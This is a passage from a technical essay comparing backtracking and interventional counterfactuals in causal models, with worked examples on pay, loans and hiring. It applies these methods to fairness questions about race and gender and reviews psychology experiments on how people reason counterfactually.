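A higher score could come from a lucky guess, which raises pay only through the score and so gives the same answer as the intervention. It could also come from more training, which raises pay both through the score and directly. Infinitely many combinations of the two also satisfy the equations.

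To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a Gaussian backtracking conditional, in which each imagined exogenous variable follows a normal distribution centred on its actual value. The variances σ_X², σ_Y² and σ_Z² represent how readily each one changes. Since U_Y* = 3 − U_X*, the most probable value of U_X* is the one that minimises

(U_X* − 1)² ÷ σ_X² + (2 − U_X*)² ÷ σ_Y²

Setting the derivative to zero gives U_X* = 1 + r/(1 + r), where r = σ_X²/σ_Y². The expected value of Z* is then 3 + r/(1 + r). If r is close to 0, training hardly ever changes and the expected pay is close to 3. The expected pay is 3.5 when r = 1 and approaches 4 as r grows. So the ratio of two variances that the modeller picked determines where the answer falls between 3 and 4.

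The answer is also a distribution rather than a single number. The variance of Z* is σ_Z² + σ_X²/(1 + r), which is 1.5 when all three variances are 1. Most of this spread comes from U_Z, which does not affect the test score and did not need to change.

### Closeness, symmetry and decomposability

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest three properties that a backtracking conditional might have. Preference for closeness means that the single most probable u* is always the actual u. Symmetry means that P_B(u* | u) = P_B(u | u*), so moving from one starting condition to another is as probable as moving back. Decomposability means that the conditional is a product with one factor for each exogenous variable, so each variable's imagined value depends only on that variable's actual value. The conditional in the firing squad calculation was decomposable, because we multiplied the probability for the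 order by the probability for A's nerve.

We can build such a conditional by choosing a distance d between starting conditions and making P_B(u* | u) proportional to exp(−d(u*, u)). The Gaussian conditional in the example has this form and all three properties. Von Kügelgen and colleagues state that every conditional built from a distance is symmetric, but this is true only if the rescaling constant is the same for every u. For example, if an exogenous variable can only be 0, 1 or 2 and the distance is the absolute difference, the probability of moving from 0 to 1 is about 0.245, but from 1 to 0 it is about 0.212. The two differ because 1 has two neighbours at distance 1 and 0 has only one.

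They also wrongly state that symmetry is equivalent to U* having the same overall distribution as U. If U is standard normal and U* is normal with mean U and variance 1, the conditional is symmetric, but U* has variance 2 overall. If we used this conditional for a whole population of applicants, the imagined applicants would have more extreme starting conditions than the real ones. The converse also fails. If U* = ρU + √(1 − ρ²)ε, where ε is a fresh standard normal draw and ρ is between 0 and 1, then U* has the same distribution as U, but the conditional is not symmetric. It also violates preference for closeness, because its most probable value is ρu rather than u. A modeller may therefore have to choose between keeping each imagined person as close as possible to the real one and keeping the distribution of the imagined population the same as that of the real one.

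At the other extreme, we can ignore what actually happened and set P_B(u* | u) = P(u*). In the pay example, the expected Z* is then 4.5, the average pay of everyone who scores 3. It is hard to call this a counterfactual about a particular person, because the calculation uses only the supposed score and nothing we know about that person.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also allow mixtures of the two approaches, proportional to P(u*)^α × exp(−β d(u*, u)). With α = β = 1 and half the squared difference as the distance, each variable's most probable imagined value is halfway between its actual value and the average. The expected Z* is then 4. A person with unusually bad luck in the real world, like this one with U_Z = −1, has milder bad luck in the imagined one.

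### Suppositions with no solution

Backtracking can only reach worlds that the equations allow, whereas an intervention can set a variable to any value. If Y = X, no starting condition makes Y and X differ. In the earlier loan example, we can't backtrack to a world where an applicant's income and savings total $60,000 and the lender still refuses. The lender's rule has no exogenous variable that could account for the refusal, so the first step would require dividing by a probability of zero.

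The lack of a solution is sometimes informative. The employer in the earlier example hires everyone from the majority and only qualified people from the minority. If we ask how a majority applicant could have been rejected while remaining in the majority, there is no solution, because no qualification score leads to a rejection.

When we do need an answer, we can combine backtracking with interventions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a method that gives each variable a switch, which counts as an extra exogenous variable. When the switch is at its normal setting, the variable follows its own equation. At any other setting, the variable takes the value the switch specifies. The backtracking conditional then covers the switches as well, so the modeller can make breaking a mechanism possible but improbable. If we hold all the ordinary exogenous variables at their actual values and move only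 one switch, we get the standard interventional counterfactual. An earlier proposal by the philosopher Tyrus Fisher uses interventions only when backtracking has no solution, and then as few as possible.

### Finding a single explanation

In explainable AI, people usually answer the rejected applicant's question, "What would have had to be different for me to be hired?", with a counterfactual explanation, which is the input closest to the real one that would change the system's decision. The usual search for this input treats features as independent, so it can make the same mistake as in the loan example, raising someone's income but not their savings.

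Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose explaining a decision by supposing a different one, y*, and finding the features x* with the highest backtracking probability, P_B(x* | y*, x, y). We can keep the explanation short by limiting how many features it mentions. Summing probabilities over all combinations of starting conditions quickly becomes impractical when there are many variables.

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, made the calculation feasible for data such as images. They train a neural network for each mechanism and require each one to be invertible, so that we can recover a variable's exogenous input exactly from the variable and its causes. The facts then determine a single u, and there is nothing to add up in the marginalisation step. One version of their method draws random samples from the distribution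 over U*. The other finds the most probable u* by solving

minimise Σ dᵢ(uᵢ*, uᵢ), subject to u* producing the supposed values

In the pay example with equal variances, this gives X* = 1.5 and Z* = 3.5. U_Z stays at −1 because changing it would increase the total distance without moving Y closer to 3.

The experiments use photographs of faces and images of handwritten digits. The digits' strokes vary in thickness and brightness, and thicker strokes tend to be brighter. If we ask how a digit would have looked with brighter strokes, the method makes the strokes thicker as well. The method relies on a known causal graph without hidden common causes. For one of the two kinds of network used, the inversion is only approximate.

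Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, object that the closest starting conditions can produce features that look very different from the person's own. Their method, BRACE, therefore minimises two distances together:

d_X(x, x*) + λ d_U(u, u*), subject to the system making the desired decision

The first term measures the change in the features, and the second measures the change in the exogenous variables. With λ = 0 we get the usual counterfactual explanation, and as λ grows we approach the deep backtracking answer.

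A test of BRACE used German credit data and a graph in which gender and age affect loan size, which in turn affects the repayment period. A logistic regression classified a 24-year-old woman who wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months as high-risk. The table shows what each method would change to make her low-risk. The last column is the loan divided by the number of months, ignoring interest.

| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Per month |
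|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $89.75 |
| Usual counterfactual explanation | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131.34 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $123.85 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112.19 |
| Deep backtracking | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76.39 |

A method based on interventions gave the same answer as the usual explanation. Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE gives more practical advice because the monthly payment rises less, by 25% with λ = 1.2 compared with 46% for the usual explanation. Deep backtracking does better still by that measure, since the payment falls by 15%. It also does better in their second example, a 27-year-old man asking for $14,027 over 60 months, where the payment rises by about 21% under deep backtracking and by at least 50% under BRACE. The better objection to deep backtracking is that the woman would have to be three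 years older.

Fatemi and colleagues kept gender fixed in the search, reasoning that telling someone to change gender is not useful advice. They let age vary, although age is also a protected characteristic and the method itself does not distinguish it from gender.

BRACE has a computational advantage because it solves one optimisation problem, whereas a method that looks for the best intervention may have to consider all 2ⁿ possible sets of n variables to intervene on. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that in invertible models one of the possible backtracking solutions always matches the interventional counterfactual. In the pay example, this is the solution in which only U_Y changes. However, the backtracking conditional may still favour a different solution.

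### Limiting which starting conditions may change

The method in *Natural counterfactuals with necessary backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the imagined case realistic and backtracks only as far as necessary. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (De Aguas and Jullum, 2026) describes that method as restricting variation to a learned manifold, roughly the region where realistic data lie.

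De Aguas and Jullum let the modeller set the limits directly. The modeller chooses a scope, meaning the set of exogenous variables that may differ between the two worlds, and all the others keep their actual values. The backtracking conditional then only has to cover the variables within the scope. They apply this to the pay example:

| Scope | Result when Y* = 3 |
|---|---|
| U_Y | Z* = 3 |
| U_X | Z* = 4 |
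| U_X and U_Y | Z* averages 3.5, with variance 0.5 |
| all three | Z* averages 3.5, with variance 1.5 |
| U_Z | no solution, because Y stays at 2 |

The two averages and variances are computed with all variances in the conditional set to 1. Leaving U_Z out of the scope removes the unnecessary spread. A scope that is too narrow may leave no solution. Widening the scope never removes a solution, as long as the wider conditional still allows every change the narrower one did.

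We can keep race or gender fixed while imagining a different decision by limiting which exogenous variables are in the scope. If gender has no causes within the model, leaving its exogenous variable out of the scope keeps it fixed. If the model includes causes of a characteristic, we have to leave their exogenous variables out too, because changes in those causes would otherwise carry through to the characteristic. Which exogenous variables to fix therefore depends on how the modeller has drawn the graph.

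The same thing happens further down the graph, as De Aguas and Jullum show with the UCI Adult dataset, which comes from US census records. They removed incomplete records, which left 45,222 people, and trained a classifier to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In their graph, sex, age and native country have no causes, and marital status comes before education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation, the four features that the classifier uses. They fitted the equations and the classifier with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The classifier was right for 78.9% of people in the test set, compared with about 75% for predicting "no" for everyone.

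They then took 200 people whom the classifier had placed below $50,000 and drew 1,000 sets of counterfactual values for each person's exogenous variables. The draws used the conditional U* = ρU + √(1 − ρ²)ε, applied after converting each exogenous variable to a normal scale. At ρ = 0, the variables in the scope are drawn independently of their actual values, and at ρ = 0.9 they stay close to them. The table shows the average probability that the classifier would have predicted a high income.

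| What may vary | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous variable for education | 7.6% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Those for all four features | 8.2% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| All exogenous variables | 8.9% | 7.6% | 5.1% |

Sex, age, native country and marital status can change only in the last row, and letting them change adds at most about one percentage point. This is weak evidence about discrimination in the real world. De Aguas and Jullum use the dataset as a test case, draw no conclusions about fairness from it, and do not claim that the graph is correct.

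When only the exogenous variable for education could vary and the prediction changed, education almost always increased (99.6% at ρ = 0). Weekly hours also increased in 76.6% of these cases, and occupation changed in 63.3%, because education affects both through the equations even when their own exogenous variables are fixed. Keeping a person's occupation the same would require a separate constraint.

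De Aguas and Jullum also tested how much of an explanation comes from the backtracking conditional, which pairs people's actual starting conditions with imagined alternatives. The actual conditions can be estimated from data, but the pairing can't. They asked what share of people with an unfavourable actual prediction and a favourable imagined one would have at least a bachelor's degree in the imagined world. They then discarded the pairing and kept only the separate distributions of actual and imagined outcomes. In 16 of 18 combinations of scope, ρ and sex, the answer could then be anywhere from 0 to 100%. When they added back only the share of people in this group, the typical range narrowed to about 12 percentage points.

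We can sometimes rewrite a scope-restricted counterfactual as an intervention that sets certain variables to their imagined values. This works if every relevant effect of the changed starting conditions passes through those variables, and if we learn nothing extra from their values about how the person would respond to them. In the Adult example, the four features meet these conditions because the classifier uses nothing else. But the result counts as recourse, a change the person could make to obtain the favourable decision, only if the person can change all four.

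### When the facts don't determine the starting conditions

The deep backtracking method and BRACE both need the facts to determine a single u. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, study models where they don't. One of their examples is:

- X₁ = U₁
- X₂ = X₁² + X₁U₂ + U₂²
- X₃ = X₁X₂ + U₃

Suppose we observe X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 1, and want to know what X₃ would have been if X₂ had been 2. From the observations, U₁ = 0 and U₃ = 1, but U₂ could be 1 or −1, because only its square matters when X₁ is 0. Both values are equally probable under the example's starting distribution.

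Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, measured here by the squared distance between starting conditions. They prove that the optimal solution moves each possible past to the nearest starting condition that satisfies the supposition. In this example, (U₁, U₂) = (0, 1) moves to about (0.187, 1.312), and (0, −1) moves to about (−0.187, −1.312). X₃ would then have been either 1.374 or 0.626, with equal probability.

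In this solution U₁ and U₂ always have the same sign, so they are dependent, but exogenous variables are supposed to be independent sources of variation. If we drew these two separately, we might get 0.187 with −1.312, which makes X₂ about 1.5 instead of 2. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that requires the imagined exogenous variables to be independent. In this version the two pasts are (0, √2) and (0, −√2), and X₃ is 1 in both cases, which happens to be the value an intervention on X₂ would give.

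Independence is not always worth requiring. Even in an ordinary model, learning an outcome can make its causes informative about each other. If a car won't start but has fuel, for example, its battery is probably flat. Liu and colleagues accept this and recommend the second version only when we want to treat the imagined starting conditions as a new population. Requiring independence can also lead to larger changes. In a model with six variables and polynomial equations, the average squared change was 0.287 without the requirement and 0.714 with their strictest method of imposing it. One complete observation in that model was compatible with 192 different starting conditions. This number can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so for now these methods suit small models.

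Liu and colleagues were motivated partly by how much the backtracking conditional affects the answer. In the example above, they tried three shapes of conditional with the same variance, and the standard deviation of the counterfactual outcome ranged from 1.55 to 1.70. Changing the width of a Gaussian conditional moved it from 2.20 to 0.42. With optimal transport, the modeller doesn't have to choose a conditional in advance, and Liu and colleagues prove that there is always a conditional that would give the same result. But this conditional may be different for each person and each question. The modeller also still has to choose how to measure distance, and recording U₁ in different units could change which past is nearest.

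Their comparison with interventions shows that the two kinds of counterfactual can differ greatly. In a model with ten variables, they ask what would have happened if X₈, which was actually 4.8, had been 10. Given the actual values of its causes, the equation for X₈ cannot produce a value above about 6.35. An intervention sets X₈ to 10 anyway, which gives a combination of values that the original equations could never generate. Backtracking reaches 10 by also changing the causes of X₈. The theorem that one backtracking solution always matches the intervention therefore does not extend to models like this one, where the mechanisms are not invertible.

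## When the two methods give different answers about race

An intervention changes a variable without changing its causes, whereas backtracking traces the change back to different causes. If we hold everything else fixed, the two methods can therefore disagree about race only in a model where race has causes, and in many fairness models it has none.

### When race has no causes in the model

In the earlier example with unequal schools, X = 0.8A + U_X and the employer hires everyone with X > 0. The minority applicant has A = 0 and U_X = −0.5, so she scores −0.5. Under do(A = 1), her score becomes 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and she gets the offer. Backtracking keeps the equation A = U_A, so A can be 1 only if U_A is 1. We hold U_X at −0.5, and her score is again 0.3.

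The same thing happens in any model where A = U_A, U_A appears in no other equation, and all the other exogenous variables keep their actual values. Every later equation then receives the same inputs whether A becomes 1 through a change in U_A or through an intervention.

We do have to hold the other variables fixed. Suppose we let U_X vary too, with a normal backtracking conditional of mean −0.5 and variance 1. Her imagined score now averages 0.3 but varies between draws, and she has a 62% chance of an offer. This isn't really a disagreement about race, because under the same conditional she would have had a 31% chance of an offer with A still at 0.

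Race and sex have no causes in the law school model of Kusner and colleagues, and sex has none in the census graph that De Aguas and Jullum used. In models like these, someone who thinks it makes no sense to imagine an applicant's race changed gains nothing by backtracking to a different race, because the result is the same imagined applicant, with the same score, as under an intervention. The answer also depends on the untestable correlation that Silva pointed out between a person's potential scores under each race. To avoid imagining a change of race, we have to ask a different question, such as what else could have led to an offer.

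### When race has a cause

A child's family comes before the child and largely settles how other people will classify the child by race. To see what this does to the two methods, imagine a town with a majority and a minority group. Let C be 1 for a majority family and 0 for a minority family. Let A be 1 if other people classify a person as a member of the majority. Usually A matches C, but U_A is 1 for the few people whom others classify differently from their family, perhaps because of adoption or mixed ancestry. The equations are:

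- C = U_C
- A = C xor U_A, meaning that A is 1 when exactly one of C and U_A is 1
- X = A + 2C + U_X
- job = yes if X > 2, otherwise no

X is a qualification score. Being born into a majority family adds 2 points, because these families have more money and live near better schools. Being seen as a member of the majority adds another point, perhaps because teachers expect more of those students. U_X represents everything else that affects the score.

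A man has C = 0, U_A = 0 and U_X = 0.5, so others classify him as a member of the minority, he scores 0.5, and the employer rejects him. Would he have got the job if A had been 1?

| How A comes to be 1 | C | U_A | X | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (What happened, with A = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| Intervention, do(A = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | no |
| Backtracking through U_A | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | no |
| Backtracking through C | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | yes |

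Under the intervention, he grows up in the same family and goes to the same schools, but everyone treats him as a member of the majority. He gains one point and still falls short, so other people's view of his race did not lose him this job.

Backtracking through U_A gives the same score and also explains how the change could have happened. In this counterfactual, he is one of the few people whom others assign a different race from the rest of their family, so all the model's equations still hold.

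When we backtrack through C, he is born into a majority family and also gets its money and schools. His score rises by three points, but only one is an effect of A. The other two come from a common cause of race and the score, so they belong to the spurious effect, which Rho and colleagues separate from the direct and indirect effects. Those two points matter to someone asking what racial inequality has done to this man's life, but they matter less to a claim against an employer who had nothing to do with his parents' income.

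The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose U_X follows a standard normal distribution, and consider everyone with C = 0 and A = 0. The intervention would turn a rejection into a job for those with U_X between 1 and 2, about 14% of the group. Backtracking through C would do so for those with U_X between −1 and 2, about 82%.

We can also get the score of 3.5 by intervening on C, since under do(C = 1), A becomes 1 and X becomes 3.5. So the methods agree about what would follow from a different family, but differ on whether "if he had belonged to the majority" includes a different family. When we intervene, we decide this by choosing which variable to set, whereas when we backtrack, it depends on the backtracking conditional.

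For example, suppose that half of families belong to the majority and that others classify 5% of people differently from their family. We use the stability rule from the firing squad calculation, with a stability of 0.8, and hold U_X at 0.5. C changes to 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and U_A changes to 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The family alone changes with probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, and U_A alone changes with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The man therefore gets the job with probability 0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 0.009), or about 92%. If we treat his family as much harder to change, with a stability of 0.99, this probability drops to about 33%.

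A modeller can remove the disagreement by leaving C out of the graph. The equations become A = U_A and X = A + U_X, with the family's two points included in U_X. Holding U_X fixed then means holding the family fixed, so both methods give 1.5. The town hasn't changed, but the modeller can now get 3.5 only by letting U_X change along with U_A. So the two methods may agree about race only because the graph starts with race.

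### What backtracking cannot tell apart

A model's reduced form maps its exogenous variables directly to the observed values, with the intermediate causal steps solved out. In the family example, the reduced form of A is U_C xor U_A. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking counterfactuals depend on a model's equations only through this map. Two models with the same exogenous variables, the same probabilities for them and the same reduced form therefore give the same answer to every backtracking question, whichever backtracking conditional we use for both.

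This follows because we never alter an equation when we backtrack, so we never need to know which variable gets its value from which.

The example has two endogenous variables, X and Y, and one exogenous variable, U. X could cause Y, Y could cause X, or U could cause both directly. X and Y both equal U in all three models, so backtracking can't distinguish the models.

The same thing can hide the difference between two kinds of employer. Suppose a town is so segregated that race fully determines postcode. Let P be 1 for a majority postcode, with A = U and P = A. One employer hires by race, so job = A. Another never looks at race and hires by postcode, so job = P. For both employers, race, postcode and job all equal U. Here is what would happen to a rejected minority applicant:

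| Supposition | Employer who uses race | Employer who uses postcode |
|---|---|---|
| A observed to be 1 (backtracking) | job | job |
| P observed to be 1 (backtracking) | job | job |
| do(A = 1) | job | job |
| do(P = 1) | no job | job |
| do(A = 1, P = 0) | job | no job |

Intervening on race alone doesn't distinguish between the employers either, because the applicant's postcode changes with her race. We have to change one while holding the other fixed, as we do when we separate direct from indirect effects. Backtracking can't do this here, because no starting condition gives a minority applicant a majority postcode. The difference matters for the remedy because, if the employers stop asking about postcodes, only the one that relies on them has to find a new way to hire.

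The example depends on the perfect match between race and postcode. If a few minority families live in majority postcodes, P needs its own exogenous variable, and the two employers no longer have the same reduced form. We can then backtrack to a minority applicant with a majority postcode, whom one employer hires and the other rejects.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also suggest that this result should make backtracking counterfactuals easier to work out from data, because we need only the reduced form and not the full equations. I think the difference is often small. In the earlier pay example, the reduced form is X = U_X, Y = U_X + U_Y and Z = 2U_X + U_Y + U_Z. If we know this and that each exogenous variable enters only its own variable's equation, we can recover the original equations, because 2U_X + U_Y + U_Z is the same as X + Y + U_Z. So for a model like this one, learning the reduced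 form is as hard as learning the equations.

An auditor can easily tell the two employers apart if they use hiring software that the auditor can query. The auditor knows the software's inputs and can submit a record with a minority race and a majority postcode, even if no such applicant exists. The limit on backtracking therefore matters mainly for the part of the causal model that nobody can query, such as how people come to live where they do.

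Suppose the auditor finds that the algorithm uses only the postcode. In this town, race might cause postcode because landlords turn away minority tenants. Or family background might cause both, because families pass on a racial classification and a house. If race and postcode match perfectly, backtracking gives the same answers in both cases. Interventional counterfactuals give different answers. If landlords are the cause, setting a minority applicant's race to majority with do(A = 1) moves her to a majority postcode, and she gets the job. If inheritance is the cause, her postcode stays the same and she doesn't get the job. The auditor needs other evidence to find out which is true, for example from sending matched minority and majority tenants to the same landlords.

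Historians face a similar limit. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite the philosopher Julian Reiss, who argued that historians backtrack when they imagine the past going differently. Reiss noticed that backtracking counterfactuals can't distinguish a chain of causes from a common cause.

### Formal systems that contain both methods

We don't have to choose one method in advance. The switches described earlier, which let a modeller break a mechanism with some probability, are called regime variables. The one for race is an exogenous variable R_A, whose normal value is "obs", short for observational. In the family example, the equation for race becomes:

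- A = C xor U_A if R_A = obs, otherwise A = R_A

As before, moving only this switch gives the intervention, here do(A = 1). If we leave every switch at "obs", we get ordinary backtracking.

A calculation can also fall between the two methods. In the one that gave the man a 92% chance of the job, suppose R_A switches to 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays at "obs". His chance falls to about 85%, because in some of the imagined worlds his race changes without his family changing. This puts both methods on one scale, but nobody can measure the 0.01, so a modeller who wanted a lower figure could make the switch more likely.

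Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, define causation in a way that works with either backtracking or interventional counterfactuals. Roughly, one event caused another if both happened and, for some true fact, the second would not have happened if the first had not happened and that fact had still held. They also require that the cause contain nothing superfluous.

Holding an extra fact fixed repairs the but-for test in some of the cases where it fails. Suppose hiring software rejects minority applicants at step one and applicants without a license at step two. It rejects a minority applicant without a license at step one. Her race is not a but-for cause, because the license check would have rejected her anyway. But the license check did not in fact reject her. If we hold that fact fixed and change her race, she gets through, so her race caused the rejection. The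 missing license did not cause it, because the software would still have rejected her at step one if she had a license. Halpern and Pass make the same point with two children who throw rocks at a bottle, where the faster rock breaks the bottle and the slower one would have broken it otherwise.

They also use the extra fact to separate causal paths. If gender affects a loan decision through both salary and the lender's view of the applicant's reliability, we can hold that view fixed and see how gender affects the decision through salary.

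But the choice between the two kinds of counterfactual can still decide the result. In the example of the man from the minority family, he doesn't get the job if we intervene on his race, whichever true facts we hold fixed, but he does if we backtrack through his family. His race therefore meets the but-for part of the definition under only one of the two kinds of counterfactual.

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, separate counterfactuals from interventions. Pearl puts causal questions on a ladder, with observation at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top, so counterfactuals presuppose interventions. Park and colleagues instead start with a single probability distribution over pairs of worlds. The two worlds can be independent, match completely or fall anywhere in between. Interventions are added separately, and only to work out what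 would happen if someone forced part of a world to be different.

Park and colleagues give the example of a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if someone had forced them to attend, or if we had observed them attending. The answers may differ, because a student who turns up unprompted is probably more diligent. We can also ask how likely it is that a student would pass with the class and fail without it. Their framework can express all three questions, and they show that it includes structural causal models as a special case.

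We could assign probabilities to pairs of actual and imagined applicants without first agreeing on what causes race or what race causes. This helps when people dispute the causal graph. But the graph is also useful because it rules out most pairings. Without it, people would have to argue about the joint distribution instead of the graph's arrows, and I'm not sure that would be easier.

### Which reading people adopt

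None of this settles what people mean when they ask, "Would he have got the job if he were white?" Psychologists have studied how people answer questions of this form, mostly by asking about imaginary machines.

Lance Rips published four such experiments in 2010. *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (Lucas and Kemp) describes the designs. In the first, components A and B "usually" or "always" made component C operate, and C needed either both of them or just one. The others varied the wording of the question, how often the components ran (95% or 5% of the time) and the causal structure. *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences* (Edwards and Rips, 2012) reports that neither Pearl's theory nor one on which people backtrack fit the answers well, but the backtracking theory came closer.

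In their first experiment, Edwards and Rips asked 32 students about machines with four components. Some students read that a component "had not operated" and others that it "had failed", a wording that suggests a fault in that component alone. Students gave backtracking explanations 65% of the time after "had not operated", but only 32% of the time after "had failed". They were also more willing to break an unreliable causal link than one that always worked. Wording might have a similar effect on questions about race. "If the recruiter had taken him for white" suggests a local change, while "if he had been white" leaves open how the change came about.

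The order of questions also affects people's answers. In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado used machines built like the firing squad, where A makes B and C operate, and these make D operate. They asked 320 people online to suppose that B had been in the opposite state. Half answered questions about A, then C, then D, and the other half answered them in the reverse order.

| Order of questions | Backtracking answers | Interventional answers | Neither pattern |
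|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first (A, C, D) | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| Effect first (D, C, A) | 15 | 68 | 77 |

About half of the participants matched neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues think people work through such questions one piece at a time instead of imagining a whole consistent world.

Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, reanalyzed these answers with a model in which people tend to stick to what they have already said. Someone who has just answered that A would not have operated carries this over to the questions about C and D. They tested each model on conditions they had left out when fitting it. Lower scores are better, and random guessing scores 83.2:

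| Model | Ignores earlier answers | Sticks to earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| Backtracking | 75.4 | 64.6 |

Backtracking fits better than the interventional method in both columns. But assuming that people stick to their earlier answers improves the fit at least as much, so a person's reply to a single counterfactual question may depend heavily on what came before it.

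Lucas and Kemp ran six experiments about hormones in mice. They analyzed the counterfactual answers of 64 people, after excluding those who got simple check questions wrong. In one experiment, hormone A causes B, B causes C, and a mouse has all three. Participants considered what would have been true if they had observed B to be absent, or if the mouse had eaten a food that prevents B. They were more likely to say that A would still be present in the food case. So people distinguish observing a difference from bringing one about, although some backtracked in both cases.

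To explain the answers, Lucas and Kemp proposed the stability rule used above, and a stability of 0.53 fit best. Their model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the average answers, compared with 0.21 for Pearl's method. This comparison is a little unfair to Pearl, because his method is a proposal about how to reason and doesn't account for people's mistakes. When Lucas and Kemp allowed for random guessing, the errors of Pearl's method shrank but were still more than twice as large as their model's. On Rips's earlier data, their model did about as well as Rips's own, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.85.

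Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman (2014), in *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals*, proposed that people backtrack if and only if they need to in order to make a statement come out true. Suppose John is drinking at a party and someone says, "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't have brought a gift." Drinking doesn't cause people to bring gifts, so the sentence makes sense only if we imagine that John is not at the party. "If John weren't drinking alcohol, then he wouldn't act wildly" makes sense without backtracking.

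In seven everyday scenarios, 128 people judged whether the speaker wanted the listener to imagine the common cause absent. They agreed 39% of the time for sentences of the first kind and 30% for the second. When 73 students judged sentences about an abstract machine, the figures were 68% and 36%. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but "if and only if" is too strong, because most answers in the everyday scenarios went against backtracking even where the sentence seemed to need it.

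A sentence about race can have the same structure as the one about the gift. Someone who hears "if he had been white, his parents would have been richer" has to imagine a different family, because a child's race does not usually make the parents rich. They don't have to imagine a different family to understand "if he had been white, the recruiter would have called him back."

Participants in these experiments reasoned about components, hormones and ordinary events such as parties and shopping. No experiment asked them to imagine someone with a different race or gender. *Thinking Structurally*, a review of how people attribute inequality to structural causes, describes people as judging causes, including those of societal issues, by imagining an intervention on a variable. But that description doesn't specify which variable they would choose. They could change how others see a man's race or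 change the family he was born into. To test this with the family example, participants could read about the man who scored 0.5 and decide whether he would have got the job if he had belonged to the majority. Those who changed only his race would say no, and those who also changed his family would say yes.

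## Whether race or gender can be intervened on

To compute an interventional counterfactual about race, we need a variable A that could have had another value for the same person. The statistician Paul Holland argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that race and gender are not such variables, and social scientists still dispute his argument.

Holland used the potential-outcomes framework, in which each unit u, such as a student, has one outcome under a treatment, Y_t(u), and another under a control condition, Y_c(u). The effect of the treatment on that student is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). We never see both outcomes, but the difference is still meaningful as long as the student could have received either condition. A student could have had different schooling, so schooling can be a cause of a test score. In Holland's view, race and gender cannot be causes, because they are attributes of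 the student rather than conditions the student could receive.

Holland compared three explanations of a woman's good exam result. "Because her teacher coached her" is causal, since the teacher could have withheld the coaching. "Because she studied" is a hard case, since nobody can assign a person to study voluntarily. "Because she is a woman" is not causal, and means only that women did better than men on average. He wrote that the woman would have to change to have a different gender, and would then "no longer be the same unit".

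Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, instead used race to describe who is affected by a cause that someone can manipulate, since such a cause may affect one group more than another. Holland illustrated this with tests constructed to shift the scores of Black and white test takers. An auditor could likewise ask whether a new hiring system has lowered Black applicants' chances more than white applicants'. That is a causal question about the system, and answering it doesn't involve imagining a change in anyone's race.

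### Impossible, undefined, or somebody else

People tend to mix together three objections to the idea of intervening on race: that nobody can change a person's race, that nobody has said what the change would be, and that the result would be a different person.

Holland wrote that causes are "only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". He stressed "in principle" because ethics and cost rule out many experiments that make perfect sense, so his argument did not rely on the practical difficulty of intervening. Epidemiologists have since argued over how much this qualification matters. Defenders of the potential-outcomes approach say that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply*, answer that these defenders have left it entirely unclear what an intervention is, and that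 in practice they keep choosing feasible examples.

The complaint about identity draws on origin essentialism, which the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous. On this view, a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm. If race is a matter of ancestry, then a person could not have had another race, because anyone with different ancestors would have been somebody else.

This causes more trouble for backtracking to a different race than for intervening. In the earlier family example, the man keeps his own parents under do(A = 1), so he is clearly the same man. Backtracking through C puts him in a majority family. If that means different biological parents, an origin essentialist will say that the man who gets the job is not him. (If it means the same parents with a different social standing, there is no difficulty.)

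Origin essentialism also doesn't obviously apply to sex. In 1991 Peter Koopman and colleagues added a single gene, Sry, to mouse embryos with two X chromosomes, and some of them developed as males. Each male grew from the same fertilised egg it would have grown from without the gene, so in mice, at least, sex can be changed in practice without changing the animal's origin.

In his 1990 essay *"But Would That Still Be Me?"*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah distinguished two meanings of the question in the title. One is whether the changed individual would be the same human being. The other is ethical and concerns the identity around which someone has built a life. A woman might say that she would not be herself as a man, and be right in the ethical sense, even though the man would be the same human being.

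How much it matters whether race or gender can be intervened on depends on the test. Counterfactual fairness compares a person with that same person under an intervention. The hypothetical comparator in British law is a different person, so an applicant can use one without claiming that they could have been white.

### One applicant, three white counterparts

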